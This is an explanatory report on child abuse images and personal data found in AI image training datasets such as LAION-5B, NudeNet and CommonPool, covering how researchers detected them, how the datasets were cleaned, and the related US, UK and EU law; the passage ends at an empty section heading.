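Since 2022, Stability AI has made more promises about its data but published fewer details. In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, the company promises to detect, remove and report CSAM in its training data, and to keep images of children separate from adult sexual content. In July 2024 it gained access to a list of fingerprints of known abuse images, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Stability AI joins IWF's mission to make internet a safer space* (2024). The company has also promised annual progress reports from 2025.

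Black Forest Labs, founded by several of Stable Diffusion's original developers, stated in its 2025 model card for the open-weight model FLUX.1 Kontext that it had filtered the training data for "multiple categories" of NSFW content. It did not state the filter's cut-off or how much data it removed.

Thiel told Hendrix that newer versions of Stable Diffusion were safer in some respects, but that their developers were less open about their training. For version 2.0, Stability AI named the dataset, the classifier and the cut-off. Because LAION had published a score for every image, an outsider could apply the same cut-off and examine what the filter removed.

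## The 2023 search for child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION's published scores and embeddings also made it possible to search LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies harmful uses of technology, ran such a search in the autumn of 2023. His main difficulty was counting images he was not allowed to look at or keep. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), he found 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008. LAION withdrew its datasets just before his report came out and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later.

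### Why nobody had counted them before

In the United States, viewing, searching for or possessing CSAM is a federal crime, even by accident. 404 Media describes the few exceptions that researchers rely on. Canadian law makes some allowance for research. In Britain, an agreement with prosecutors lets the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) download and view abuse images. In Indiana, local police have deputized two Purdue University researchers, who do this work in a secure police building.

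Thiel told Hendrix that people who worked with LAION-5B had known something of the problem, but only from anecdotes. In August 2022 someone reported an entry to Hugging Face, which hosted a copy of the dataset, because its text seemed to describe child abuse. One of LAION-5B's engineers answered seven months later that the link was dead and the team had removed it anyway. When the AI researcher Alex Champandard raised the subject online, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, replied that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM in the data and had found none.

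Champandard also tipped off Thiel, who had worked on security at Facebook and Instagram. The first sample that Thiel's team checked contained no known abuse images, but in September 2023 the team began to work out a better way to search.

### How the search worked

Thiel's team started with the images that LAION's classifier had given the highest NSFW scores, and used keywords to find others. A random sample would have been nearly useless, because even the final count was only one suspected image per 1.8 million pairs.

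Thiel's team checked these images with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's perceptual fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The team sent only each image's web address, and Microsoft's computers fetched and checked the image, so it never reached Stanford. Thiel recalled that the service accepts about five requests a second by default. At that rate, checking the 180 million pairs that LAION had flagged as NSFW would take more than a year, and checking the whole dataset would take 37 years.

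When PhotoDNA found a match, the team sent the image's address to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity that runs Canada's hotline for reporting online child exploitation and is allowed to view such images. C3P's staff confirmed or rejected the match, or recorded that they could not tell the person's age. The team needed these checks before it searched for similar images, because a false match would have led it to search for images resembling a harmless one.

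LAION had already computed a CLIP embedding for every image. The team could therefore take the embedding of a confirmed abuse image, list the entries with the closest embeddings, and send their addresses to PhotoDNA, all without opening a picture. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the results for one segment of the non-English data:

| Stage of the search | Images |
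|---|---|
| Matches at the start | 27 |
| Candidates with similar embeddings | 2,773 |
| Candidates still online | 1,954 |
| New PhotoDNA matches | 88 |
| Distinct images among the new matches | 43 |

About one in 22 of the candidates that were still online matched a known abuse image, so this step made the search far more efficient. Some images appeared up to eight times, even though LAION had checked for duplicate URLs.

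The team set up a temporary cloud system to check images that PhotoDNA did not flag. The system ran a classifier from the child-safety organization Thorn that estimates the probability that an image is CSAM, even if the image has not been identified before. C3P then reviewed the highest-scoring images.

Finally, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of such material, gave the team a list of exact fingerprints. LAION-5B's metadata also included exact fingerprints, so the team only had to compare the two lists. This method misses altered copies, but unlike PhotoDNA, it can identify an image whose link stopped working after LAION computed its fingerprint.

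According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed no abuse images. They reported the images' web addresses to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) so that the images could be taken down.

### Which total is right

The 3,226 entries are those that at least one method marked as suspected CSAM, and outsiders verified 1,008 of them. C3P did not necessarily judge the other 2,218 to be harmless. Some were probably dead links, which it could not view.

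Some reports gave a different total. *Researchers uncover child abuse imagery in popular AI training dataset*, an article in The Verge (David, 2023), reported at least 1,679 illegal images, and *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* (Gupta, 2024) repeated the number. Stanford's library record for *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) lists seven revisions, six of them within a week of publication and the last in April 2024, but does not describe the changes. The first revision is dated December 21, the day after David's article, so the revisions don't readily explain the difference. The figure of 1,679 may come from a different way of counting the confirmed images.

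Thiel's report also states that anyone who had downloaded LAION-5B's images, even in late 2023, would possess "thousands of illegal images". About one thousand were confirmed. "Thousands" is plausible, but it depends on how many of the suspected images were illegal and how many illegal images the search missed.

### Why the search missed some images

404 Media quotes the report as calling its count "inherently a significant undercount". About 30% of the links that Thiel's team checked were dead. If those had led to abuse images as often as the working links did, the full number would be about 43% higher than the number found (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43).

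The lists of known images are also incomplete, and Thorn's classifier makes mistakes. Because the search began with high NSFW scores, an abuse image that LAION's classifier had scored as harmless was unlikely to reach PhotoDNA. LAION-5B also contains many intimate pictures, such as nude selfies, that people probably never agreed to publish, and it is often impossible to tell whether the person in them is an adult. Thiel treats these pictures as a separate problem.

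Thiel told Hendrix that dead links alone might make the true number 30 to 50% higher than what his team could analyze. His "gut feeling" was that it was two to five times what they found. He did not say whether he meant the suspected images, which would give about 6,500 to 16,000, or the confirmed ones, which would give about 2,000 to 5,000. The 30 to 50% estimate follows fairly directly from the share of dead links, while the higher one is a guess by someone who knew the data well.

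### Why LAION's own filter missed them

Thiel doubted that an image model would understand some of the category words in LAION's filter, and pointed out that people who post abuse images don't usually describe them in such plain terms. He told Jones (2023), in *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children*, that "AI enthusiasts" without much experience of safety measures seemed to have built the dataset.

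Lists of known abuse images keep growing, so some of the images Thiel found in 2023 may not have been on them in 2021 or 2022. His view that LAION could have removed every known image with a child-protection organization's help is therefore probably too optimistic about the images he found. Thiel uses the growth of the lists to explain why mainstream social media and adult sites still hosted some of the images. Such sites usually check a picture when someone uploads it, so they miss pictures uploaded before the checks began or before the image was listed, unless they scan their old files.

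LAION's developers knew that their filter might miss illegal images. When asked about such images in the group's public chat in 2021, lead engineer Richard Vencu wrote that they had tried to eliminate them but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". According to Gupta, reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, raised severe ethical concerns about the LAION-5B paper. The ethics reviewers still recommended accepting it because the dataset would circulate anyway, and the paper won an award.

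### LAION's reply

LAION (2023) responded on December 19, a day before the report came out. It said that its datasets contained only links and that it had developed "rigorous filters" for illegal content before releasing the datasets. It declared a "zero tolerance policy" and temporarily took down its datasets, including LAION-400M. LAION was already working with the IWF and invited the Stanford researchers to join. After speaking to the data protection commissioner in Hamburg, it added that EU privacy law required the immediate deletion of the CSAM data.

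LAION later complained that it had first heard of the findings from the press, one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION. The complaint seems fair, because LAION took the datasets offline as soon as it heard, and a private warning would probably have ended official downloads several weeks earlier. But Stanford had reported the links to NCMEC and C3P, which, unlike LAION, could press websites to delete the images.

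Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, said it was up to LAION to scan and filter what it took from the archive, according to O'Brien and Hadero (2023) in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*. OpenAI told them that it did not use LAION's data. Google told 404 Media that Imagen had not used LAION's data since its first, unreleased version. Thiel had not scanned any other dataset, but he suspected that private ones had the same problem to varying degrees.

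### How to remove links without publishing them

Thiel initially expected that finding the illegal entries and having them deleted would solve the problem. But LAION-5B was stored in repositories that record every change, so deleting a few thousand links would have created a public list of them. Anyone with an old copy of the dataset could also have made the list by comparing it with the new version. Thiel was not sure whether publishing such a list would be legal.

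He came to think that the datasets should be either scrapped or changed much more. A new version could, for example, leave out all explicit images or all images of children, so that the illegal links would make up only a tiny part of what was removed.

LAION (2024) used a similar idea for Re-LAION-5B, which it released on August 30, 2024. It had hoped to finish in late January, according to The Decoder, but its partners supplied their lists of fingerprints between February and April. LAION could compare these lists with exact fingerprints of its own images, so it never had to open a suspicious link. It had computed its fingerprints in early 2023 to stop anyone from slipping different pictures into the dataset.

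| Who supplied the list | Fingerprints on the list | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches total 2,861, but because the lists overlap, LAION counted 2,236 different links. These include the 1,008 that outsiders had confirmed for Stanford.

The table shows that the number of links found depends heavily on the list used. A developer who had used only the IWF's list would have found 18 of the 2,236 links. Together, the two child-protection organizations' lists cover at most 1,147, so nearly half of the links were found only through Thiel's search. This also qualifies his claim about what consulting such an organization would have achieved. He had in mind perceptual fingerprints, computed while LAION was downloading the images, which would have caught altered copies that exact fingerprints miss.

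LAION removed millions of other links to hide which 2,236 had been matched. In the main version, "research", it also deleted pairs with an NSFW score above 0.95 if their text triggered a keyword filter based on advice from child-protection organizations. This brought the number of pairs removed to about 65 million. The wider deletion may also have removed links to abuse images that were not on any list. The stricter version, "research-safe", leaves out all pairs with an NSFW score above 0.45, for a total of about 176 million pairs removed.

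LAION also removed links to ordinary photographs of children. Human Rights Watch had reported 399 links to personal pictures of Brazilian and Australian children, none of them CSAM. LAION found private information in only some of them but deleted every match as a precaution. Human Rights Watch (2024) welcomed the removal, because a model trained on photographs of real children can help people make convincing fakes of other children.

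### Is 2,236 an upper limit?

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the number of links to potential CSAM known to its partners, and says this figure refutes claims that there were many thousands. LAION is right that many of the links were probably dead by then and that nobody has shown the higher estimates to be correct.

But the dataset may have contained more than 2,236 abuse images, because LAION's exact fingerprints could not match altered copies or images that no organization had found. LAION does not explain why at least 1,400 of the fingerprints on Thiel's list matched nothing in its records. It also assumes that the 1,228 links beyond Stanford's 1,008 were very likely dead, though some may have been working links that Thiel's team never checked, because the team had put only hundreds of thousands of images through PhotoDNA.

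Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Thiel's search on Re-LAION-5B. The closest later check is in *MONET* (2026), which describes a dataset drawn partly from the "research-safe" version. Its builders ran further nudity detectors over their combined data and removed another 1.19 million images, but some of these came from other sources, and the detectors flagged NSFW images in general.

### Old copies and trained models

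Re-LAION-5B doesn't change the copies of LAION-5B that people already have. LAION urges them to switch to the new version, or to compare the two and delete any entries missing from the new one, but it can't force them to. Deleting a link also doesn't remove the image from the web, as LAION's spokesperson told Fortune (2024).

The new release reduces one risk for people who download the images again, because they can compare each file with LAION's fingerprint and discard it if someone has replaced the original picture. Researchers must give their affiliation to get access. LAION still strongly advises against using the data in industry, although the license permits it, as LAION-5B's did.

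Models already trained on the images are harder to deal with because many people have copies on their own computers. Thiel praised LAION's improvements but told ABC News that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

The first versions of Stable Diffusion had no NSFW cut-off, but they did not train on all 3,226 suspected images. Their developers used the English part of LAION-5B, which contained 788 of the 1,714 entries that matched Thiel's list. According to LAION, the overwhelming majority of matched images had NSFW scores above 0.99. If so, the filter for version 2.0 would have removed nearly all of them, and even the loose cut-off of 0.98 in version 2.1 would have removed most.

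The effect of these images on what the models could draw is less clear. Before the investigation, researchers had attributed the models' ability to produce abuse images only to combining concepts learned separately. Thiel wrote that the CSAM "likely does still exert influence" beyond this, but he did not test it by comparing models trained with and without the images. He also warned that a model can copy images repeated in its training data and so reproduce the likeness of a real victim.

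Deleting known CSAM does not prevent a model from combining what it learns from legal images of children and legal erotic images to generate new CSAM. The report therefore recommended that developers who train a model on erotic images leave out pictures of children, according to Courthouse News. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, lists as an open question whether removing even 99.9% of the abuse images from a dataset would stop a model from learning to make them. Researchers can't test this directly because generating such images is illegal.

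## Abuse images in private training data, and what the law asks of developers

Thiel suspected that companies' private training data also contained abuse images, but he had no way to search it. The first large figures came from Amazon, which searched its own data. In 2025 it sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected CSAM, but its later review found that 99.6% of them were false alarms. The number of reports comes from Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data*, published in January 2026, before that review.

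### Amazon's million reports

Amazon trains its AI models partly on material from the public web. In 2025 it used hash matching to scan billions of images and videos for child sexual abuse material before training. The company removed every match and reported it to NCMEC's CyberTipline. A spokesperson quoted in The Star's reprint of the investigation, *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), said Amazon had used "an over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, and that this produced many false positives.

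Amazon later published the results in its transparency report for 2025. It had filed 1,098,047 reports from these scans. Its staff then reviewed them and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, or one in 251, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671.

The software checked "billions" of files, which means at least two billion, so it wrongly flagged at most one harmless file in about 1,800. But abuse images are so rare that even this low false positive rate produced 250 false alarms for every actual abuse image.

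Amazon has not said how many billions of files it scanned, so outsiders cannot calculate how common the confirmed images were. The rate would be one in 457,000 if it scanned two billion files, and one in 2.3 million if it scanned ten billion. LAION-5B's rate, one suspected image per 1.8 million pairs, falls within that range. This fits Thiel's suspicion, although the two searches used different methods.

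The loose threshold made sense for cleaning the data, because losing a million harmless files out of billions hardly affects training. It made much less sense for reporting, since NCMEC uses reports to find children in danger. Amazon already treats removal and reporting differently in its photo storage service, where people check each match. It could have removed from the training data everything the software flagged, but reported only what reviewers confirmed.

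### What NCMEC could do with the reports

NCMEC mainly complained that the reports lacked detail. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon had provided almost no information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. She called the reports "inactionable". Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, so NCMEC had little to gain from criticizing it publicly.

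Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies AI-generated abuse material, wrote to NCMEC about the reports and published her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. According to an update to the letter, NCMEC replied that the reports had included neither the files nor their fingerprints. NCMEC also told her that it had learned of the false positives only the week before.

Amazon's spokesperson said the company did not have the data for an actionable report "because of how this data is sourced". According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon also said it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024, when it set up its reporting channel. But the company later gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images, so it either had the addresses all along or could recover them. It also promised to include such information in future reports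 where available.

The delay mattered because a web address is enough for NCMEC to ask a website's host to remove an image. In NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the average time from such a notice to removal was 2.6 days. Some of the images that Amazon found early in 2025 may have stayed online for a year longer than necessary. NCMEC has since said that Amazon's reports from early 2026 were significantly better.

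Other developers told Bloomberg that they also scan their training data. Google and OpenAI had found potential CSAM and reported it. Anthropic had reported none from its training data, and Meta did not comment on whether it had found any. McNulty said in January that companies other than Amazon had made only "a handful of reports". However, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), published in March, cites more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data besides Amazon's. NCMEC did not name the companies or explain the difference.

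### What a hash match does and does not establish

An exact match is strong evidence that a file is CSAM, because NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its fingerprint to the list they share with companies.

A perceptual match is weaker evidence than an exact match, since it shows only that two images have similar fingerprints. Amazon presumably used perceptual matching, because exact matching has no threshold to loosen. Some false matches are almost certain because there are so many comparisons. If Amazon compared two billion files with a list as long as NCMEC's, which had 12.1 million fingerprints at the end of 2025, it made about 24 quadrillion comparisons. One false match in every 22 billion comparisons would produce all of Amazon's false alarms.

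Even a correct match doesn't identify the person who posted the image or show that it is still online. It also doesn't mean a model learned from the image, since Amazon removed its matches before training. Amazon's count of 4,376 is a minimum, because hash matching finds only images already on a list.

Amazon said that none of its reports involved AI-generated material, but many people also took them as evidence that AI was generating abuse images. NCMEC's form has a single checkbox labeled "Generative AI", and Pfefferkorn found that companies tick it for very different reasons. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports.

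NCMEC's March breakdown separates these cases:

| AI-related reports to NCMEC in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected CSAM in training data, from Amazon | 1.1 million |
| CSAM in training data, from other companies | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from uploaded images and text | Over 30,000 |
| Users altering CSAM files with AI tools | Over 145,000 |
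| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell | Over 133,000 |

NCMEC gives the total as more than 1.5 million, somewhat more than the sum of these categories. The Amazon row includes the reports that turned out to be false alarms.

Pfefferkorn blamed both organizations. She thought Amazon should have explained its scans from the start and that NCMEC should redesign its form. She also said the misunderstanding was unfair to Amazon, because it made a company that was checking its data look like one whose products generated abuse images.

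### Abuse images in a dataset for nudity detectors

Abuse images have also reached the data that researchers use to build filters. NudeNet, a dataset for training software to detect nudity, contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornographic websites. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), the charity that had verified matches for Thiel, checked the dataset using image matching and manual review. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, C3P reports nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims.

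That is about one image in 1,000, a far higher share than in LAION-5B. This is unsurprising because NudeNet's makers deliberately collected nude images, while most of LAION-5B is ordinary pictures. C3P did not search for abuse images that were new to it, so the real number may be higher.

The dataset had been available on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, since June 2019. The images became unavailable there after C3P sent the site a removal notice. By then, C3P had found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier or model.

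So few images probably had little effect on how well the classifier works. More seriously, researchers who downloaded the dataset to help remove sexual images had images of real children being abused on their computers, most likely without knowing it. C3P recommends that people who distribute or use such datasets check them with an organization that can legally verify images, and that university ethics boards ask where a project's data came from.

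### A duty to report, but not to search

In the United States, federal law (section 2258A) requires companies to report suspected CSAM to the CyberTipline when they become aware of it on their platforms or servers. This duty was in force well before companies began scanning AI training data. The law does not require companies to search for CSAM, and using NCMEC's list of fingerprints is voluntary. At the end of 2025, 78 companies had access to the list.

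The law also lets companies decide much of what to include in a report, so Amazon did not have to tell NCMEC where it had found the images.

This duty can expose abuse images in a closed dataset, but only to NCMEC, and only if the developer looks for them. NCMEC publishes the number of reports from each company, which is how outsiders first noticed Amazon's reports. But a high number may reflect a thorough search, a loose threshold or badly contaminated data. A company that never scans its data may have nothing to report and so avoid the bad publicity Amazon received.

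### How the ban on possession limits testing

The ban on possessing CSAM, which complicated Thiel's search, also makes it risky for a developer to test whether its own model can generate such images, because a successful test creates one. The Home Office explained in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that this keeps developers from identifying when their safeguards fail.

Since June 29, 2026, section 111 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed the government to make regulations that protect authorized testers from prosecution. The testers may examine whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to do so. Prohibited material covers CSAM, extreme pornography, and intimate images made without the person's consent.

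Before anyone can be authorized under the act, the government must make regulations, with Parliament's approval, and then choose the testers. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), these could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The government can attach conditions to an authorization, charge fees for it and withdraw it, and the regulations can make it a crime to break the conditions. Officials also planned to have a group of experts design safeguards against leaks and support for the people who do the tests.

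Authorized testing would help developers find out what their models can do, but it would reveal little about their training data. A model may generate an abuse image by combining things it learned from legal pictures, or refuse to generate one even though it was trained on illegal images. The definition of testing concerns what a technology can create, so it does not clearly protect someone who searches a dataset for existing images.

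The same act makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI model designed to create CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence needs separate regulations to bring it into force. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) states that the offence targets offenders who optimize models for this purpose and will not criminalize AI developers. The offence therefore doesn't require the maker of a general image generator to check its training data.

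### The American proposal on screening

Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* in July 2025. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, one year to publish guidance on how to detect, remove and report CSAM in datasets that developers collect by scraping.

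Following the guidance would be voluntary. As an incentive, developers and data collectors that followed it could not be sued over how they detected, removed or reported the material, unless they acted with gross negligence or worse. This protection might encourage smaller dataset builders to look for abuse images. But the bill refers to a "cause of action", which normally means a civil lawsuit, so it may not protect a researcher from prosecution for possession. The bill would not change the duty to report.

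The bill would probably lead to more reports to NCMEC, but it would not require developers to publish what they found. As of June 2026, LegiList's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) listed no action on the bill after its referral to a committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

### What disclosure laws require

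Two laws do require developers to publish information about their training data:

| | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians |
| What they must publish | A summary on an official template, including the main public datasets and websites they used | A general description of their datasets, including sources, approximate size and whether they contain personal information |
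| From when | August 2, 2025, for new models; August 2, 2027, for older ones | January 1, 2026, for systems released or substantially changed since 2022 |
| Information on cleaning | What they do to remove illegal content | Whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why |

Neither law requires a developer to report how many illegal images it found, how it searched for them, or how many it probably missed. Google's summary under the EU law, for example, is vague.

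The summaries can still help indirectly. If a developer names a public dataset in which researchers have found abuse images, outsiders know to ask which version the developer used and how it cleaned the data. They don't have this starting point if the developer collected the data with its own crawler, as large companies often do.

### Why developers keep their data secret

Competition is one reason developers keep their training data private. OpenAI cited both competition and safety in 2023, when it declined to describe how it had built the dataset for its language model GPT-4. A detailed list of sources could help rivals copy a dataset that was expensive to assemble. It could also give copyright owners evidence for lawsuits, though companies have little reason to acknowledge that concern publicly.

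There is a stronger safety argument for keeping the addresses of abuse images secret, as LAION did when it cleaned LAION-5B.

Thiel told Bloomberg that companies should be more open about how they gather and analyze their data. He thinks they prioritize collecting data quickly far above checking it for safety, and warns that attempts to remove CSAM always leave some errors. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, said that over the past year more companies had begun asking for help cleaning their datasets. Both describe an industry that has only recently started to check its data carefully, which is a good reason not to rely on its assurances.

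The arguments for secrecy don't justify withholding everything. A developer could publish how many files it scanned, which lists and threshold it used, and how many matches its reviewers confirmed. Publishing these details wouldn't reveal the address of an illegal image or help a rival much in building the dataset. Amazon has published its confirmed count and the share of false alarms, which is more than the other companies in Bloomberg's investigation told its reporters.

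Outsiders can find abuse images that the makers of an open dataset missed, as Thiel did with LAION-5B and C3P did with NudeNet. But publishing a dataset also spreads any such images in it. LAION-5B was public for 21 months before LAION withdrew it, and NudeNet for about six years before C3P's finding, so many people may have downloaded illegal images from them. Amazon, by contrast, removed the images it found before training and did not pass them on to other developers. Keeping a dataset closed in this way is safer for the children in the pictures, provided that the company searches well and promptly reports where it found the images, neither of which outsiders can currently check.

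## CommonPool: private documents in the data, and people removed by the filter

CommonPool is an open dataset of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, more than twice as many as LAION-5B. Because it is open, outsiders could check what its makers' filters had left in and which people a later filter removed. Rachel Hong of the University of Washington led two audits of it. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, she and her colleagues searched for personal information and found passports, credit cards and job seekers' résumés. *Who's in and who's out?* reports that CLIP filtering, which usually follows the makers' filters, discarded images of women more often than images of men.

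### A contest for filters

In DataComp, a machine-learning competition that began in April 2023, entrants compete by choosing which image-caption pairs to train on. They all use the same training program and the same amount of computing power, whereas most competitions give everyone the same dataset and let them vary the training. The organizers score the resulting CLIP models on 38 tasks, most of which involve recognizing what a picture shows.

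CommonPool is the set of image-caption pairs that entrants choose from. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) describe in *DataComp* how they built it. They found about 88 billion image addresses with alt text in web pages that Common Crawl had copied between 2014 and 2022. They tried to download about 40 billion of the images and succeeded with 16.8 billion. Safety filters removed about 19% of these. The team then removed images that closely resembled those in the competition's tests, and randomly selected 12.8 billion of the remaining pairs. Like LAION, the team published only links, captions and scores. It also offers smaller random samples, the smallest with 12.8 million pairs.

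### The safety steps and their thresholds

The team checked captions with Detoxify, a free program that gives a text seven scores between 0 and 1 for qualities such as obscenity, insult and threat. It discarded an image-caption pair if any score was above 0.1. Some sexual captions still got through, and the program handled acronyms and innuendo poorly. But lowering the cut-off to 0.01 would have flagged 35% of captions as insults.

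To filter images, the team retrained LAION's NSFW classifier and deleted every pair that scored above 0.1, whereas LAION had only tagged such pairs. In a test on 40,000 random images, the classifier flagged 14.4% and Google's commercial detector flagged 3.5%. Google's detector therefore passed at least three quarters of the images that the classifier flagged, so the filter was strict.

The filter still left sexual material in the pool. *Who's in and who's out?* found 211 sexually explicit captions among about 400,000 pairs, which would mean nearly 7 million in all of CommonPool. The true number is probably higher, because the auditors read only English captions from sites that the internet company Cloudflare classifies as pornographic, violent or extremist. The paper suggests a simple extra filter that drops every pair from such sites.

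The last step protects privacy. CommonPool's download tool blurs every face that a face-detection program called SCRFD scores above 0.3. In a test on 3,293 images, SCRFD's recall was 90.5%, compared with 93.8% for Amazon's commercial software, Rekognition. Users can turn the blurring off. The dataset also includes the position of every detected face, which makes faces easier to extract.

Blurring faces made little difference to the CLIP models in the competition, whose average score fell from 30.1% to 29.8% in one comparison. Gadre and colleagues expect it to matter more for image generators, which have to generate faces. Developers of text-to-image models therefore have the most reason to turn blurring off.

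None of these steps screens for names, addresses or identity documents. CommonPool's documentation says the dataset is "highly likely" to contain sensitive data and that nobody notified the people concerned. The documentation also advises against using it in products, but the license permits commercial use, as LAION's does. By 2025 people had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times.

### Passports, credit cards and résumés

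Hong's team of computer scientists and lawyers downloaded the smallest version of CommonPool in April 2025. About 21% of the links no longer worked. The team used software to read any text in the remaining images, then ran Microsoft's Presidio, which detects personal information, on that text and the captions. Presidio often mistakes random digits for account numbers, so people inspected the images it flagged and counted only what they could confirm.

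Researchers found images in CommonPool of credit cards with the holder's name and security code, driver's licenses, passports, birth certificates and US social security numbers. One picture shows a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gives the child's full name and medical condition. The researchers also found 142 image-caption pairs that included a person's full name with their religion, race or sexual orientation. One of these pairs named a high school student at a queer event. The student had given the photograph to a news site for an interview.

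The team counted résumés more systematically. Of 3,634 images containing words such as "resume" or "cover letter", 805 showed a legible document that wasn't obviously fake. The researchers then looked for each person online and accepted 168 of the résumés as real because at least three details, such as a job title or graduation year, matched a public profile or news story.

The sample is one thousandth of CommonPool, so 168 résumés correspond to 168,000 in the whole dataset. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* gives a range of 136,000 to 200,000, allowing for sampling error. These are counts of images, and the same résumé can appear on several sites, so the number of people may be lower. But the total may also be too low, because the search missed most résumés in other languages and the check excluded real people without a public profile. If all 805 résumés were real, the total would be about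 800,000.

Most of the 168 résumés included contact details. Some also listed a disability, a criminal record, a passport number or the birth dates of the person's children. Bing, Pinterest and the presentation site SlideShare hosted 134 of the résumés, so in many cases the job seeker may not have posted the copy there.

### Faces that escaped blurring

To find faces that SCRFD had missed, the auditors ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images. Rekognition detected a face in 1,445 images where SCRFD had detected none. The auditors looked at all 1,445 and found real people in 854 and drawings in 357. The other 234 were false alarms. At a rate of 854 in 100,000, SCRFD missed real people's faces in about 109 million CommonPool images, with a range of 100 to 119 million. This is a minimum, since it leaves out faces that both programs missed and group pictures in which SCRFD found only some of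 the faces.

The number is huge, but SCRFD didn't necessarily do worse than its test had suggested. Rekognition found faces in about 19,000 of the 100,000 images, so SCRFD missed everyone in fewer than one in 20 of those.

Most of the missed faces were smaller than about 20 by 20 pixels, which makes them hard to recognize, but 52 of the 854 images had a name in the caption or the picture. At that rate, nearly 7 million pairs in CommonPool combine an unblurred face with a name.

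Blurring also does not remove the information that cameras store in image files. About 102,000 images in the sample had location data, and a closer check of 5,000 of them found exact coordinates in 28.6%. CommonPool's download tool saves this information along with the picture.

### Photographs of children in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, which overlaps substantially with CommonPool, contains similar material. In June 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported 170 photographs of Brazilian children in it. One shows a two-year-old girl touching her newborn sister's fingers, and the caption and file give both girls' names and the hospital's location. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 photographs of Australian children. One shows two boys, aged three and four, holding paintbrushes in front of a mural, and the caption gives their full names, their ages and the name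 of their preschool in Perth.

The photographs showed 720 children in all, according to Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024). The organization had reviewed fewer than 5,850 pairs, less than 0.0001% of the dataset, and did not say how it chose them. It probably searched for pictures of children, in which case we can't scale its count up to the whole dataset as Hong's team did with résumés.

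The evidence that the photographs in LAION-5B harm children's privacy is much stronger than the evidence that they contribute to sexual deepfakes. Anyone with the dataset could learn where two named boys went to preschool. Human Rights Watch connects the photographs to deepfakes such as those that about 50 girls in Melbourne reported in June 2024, but whoever made these started from pictures on the girls' social media profiles, so removing the photographs from LAION-5B would not have prevented them. A few hundred photographs also add very little to a model's ability to draw children, although millions add a lot.

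### Why ordinary filters keep private material

The photograph from Perth would pass every filter described so far. Its caption has no obscene or threatening words, and the picture shows two clothed children painting. The picture isn't illegal, so it isn't on any list of known abuse images. The caption describes the picture, so the pair would probably get a good CLIP score.

The harm depends on who the boys are and whether their parents agreed to this use. An advertising agency could publish an almost identical picture of two child models with their parents' permission, and no classifier could learn to tell the two pictures apart.

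Some private material, such as passports and credit cards, is easier to deal with. Training an image model doesn't require legible pictures of them, so a dataset builder can remove them without knowing whether anyone agreed to publish them. Software that recognizes such documents would make mistakes, as Presidio did, but losing some harmless pictures of forms and tickets would do little damage. Reading the text in billions of images would take a lot of computing power, which may be one reason CommonPool's makers didn't do it.

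### The argument that the material was already public

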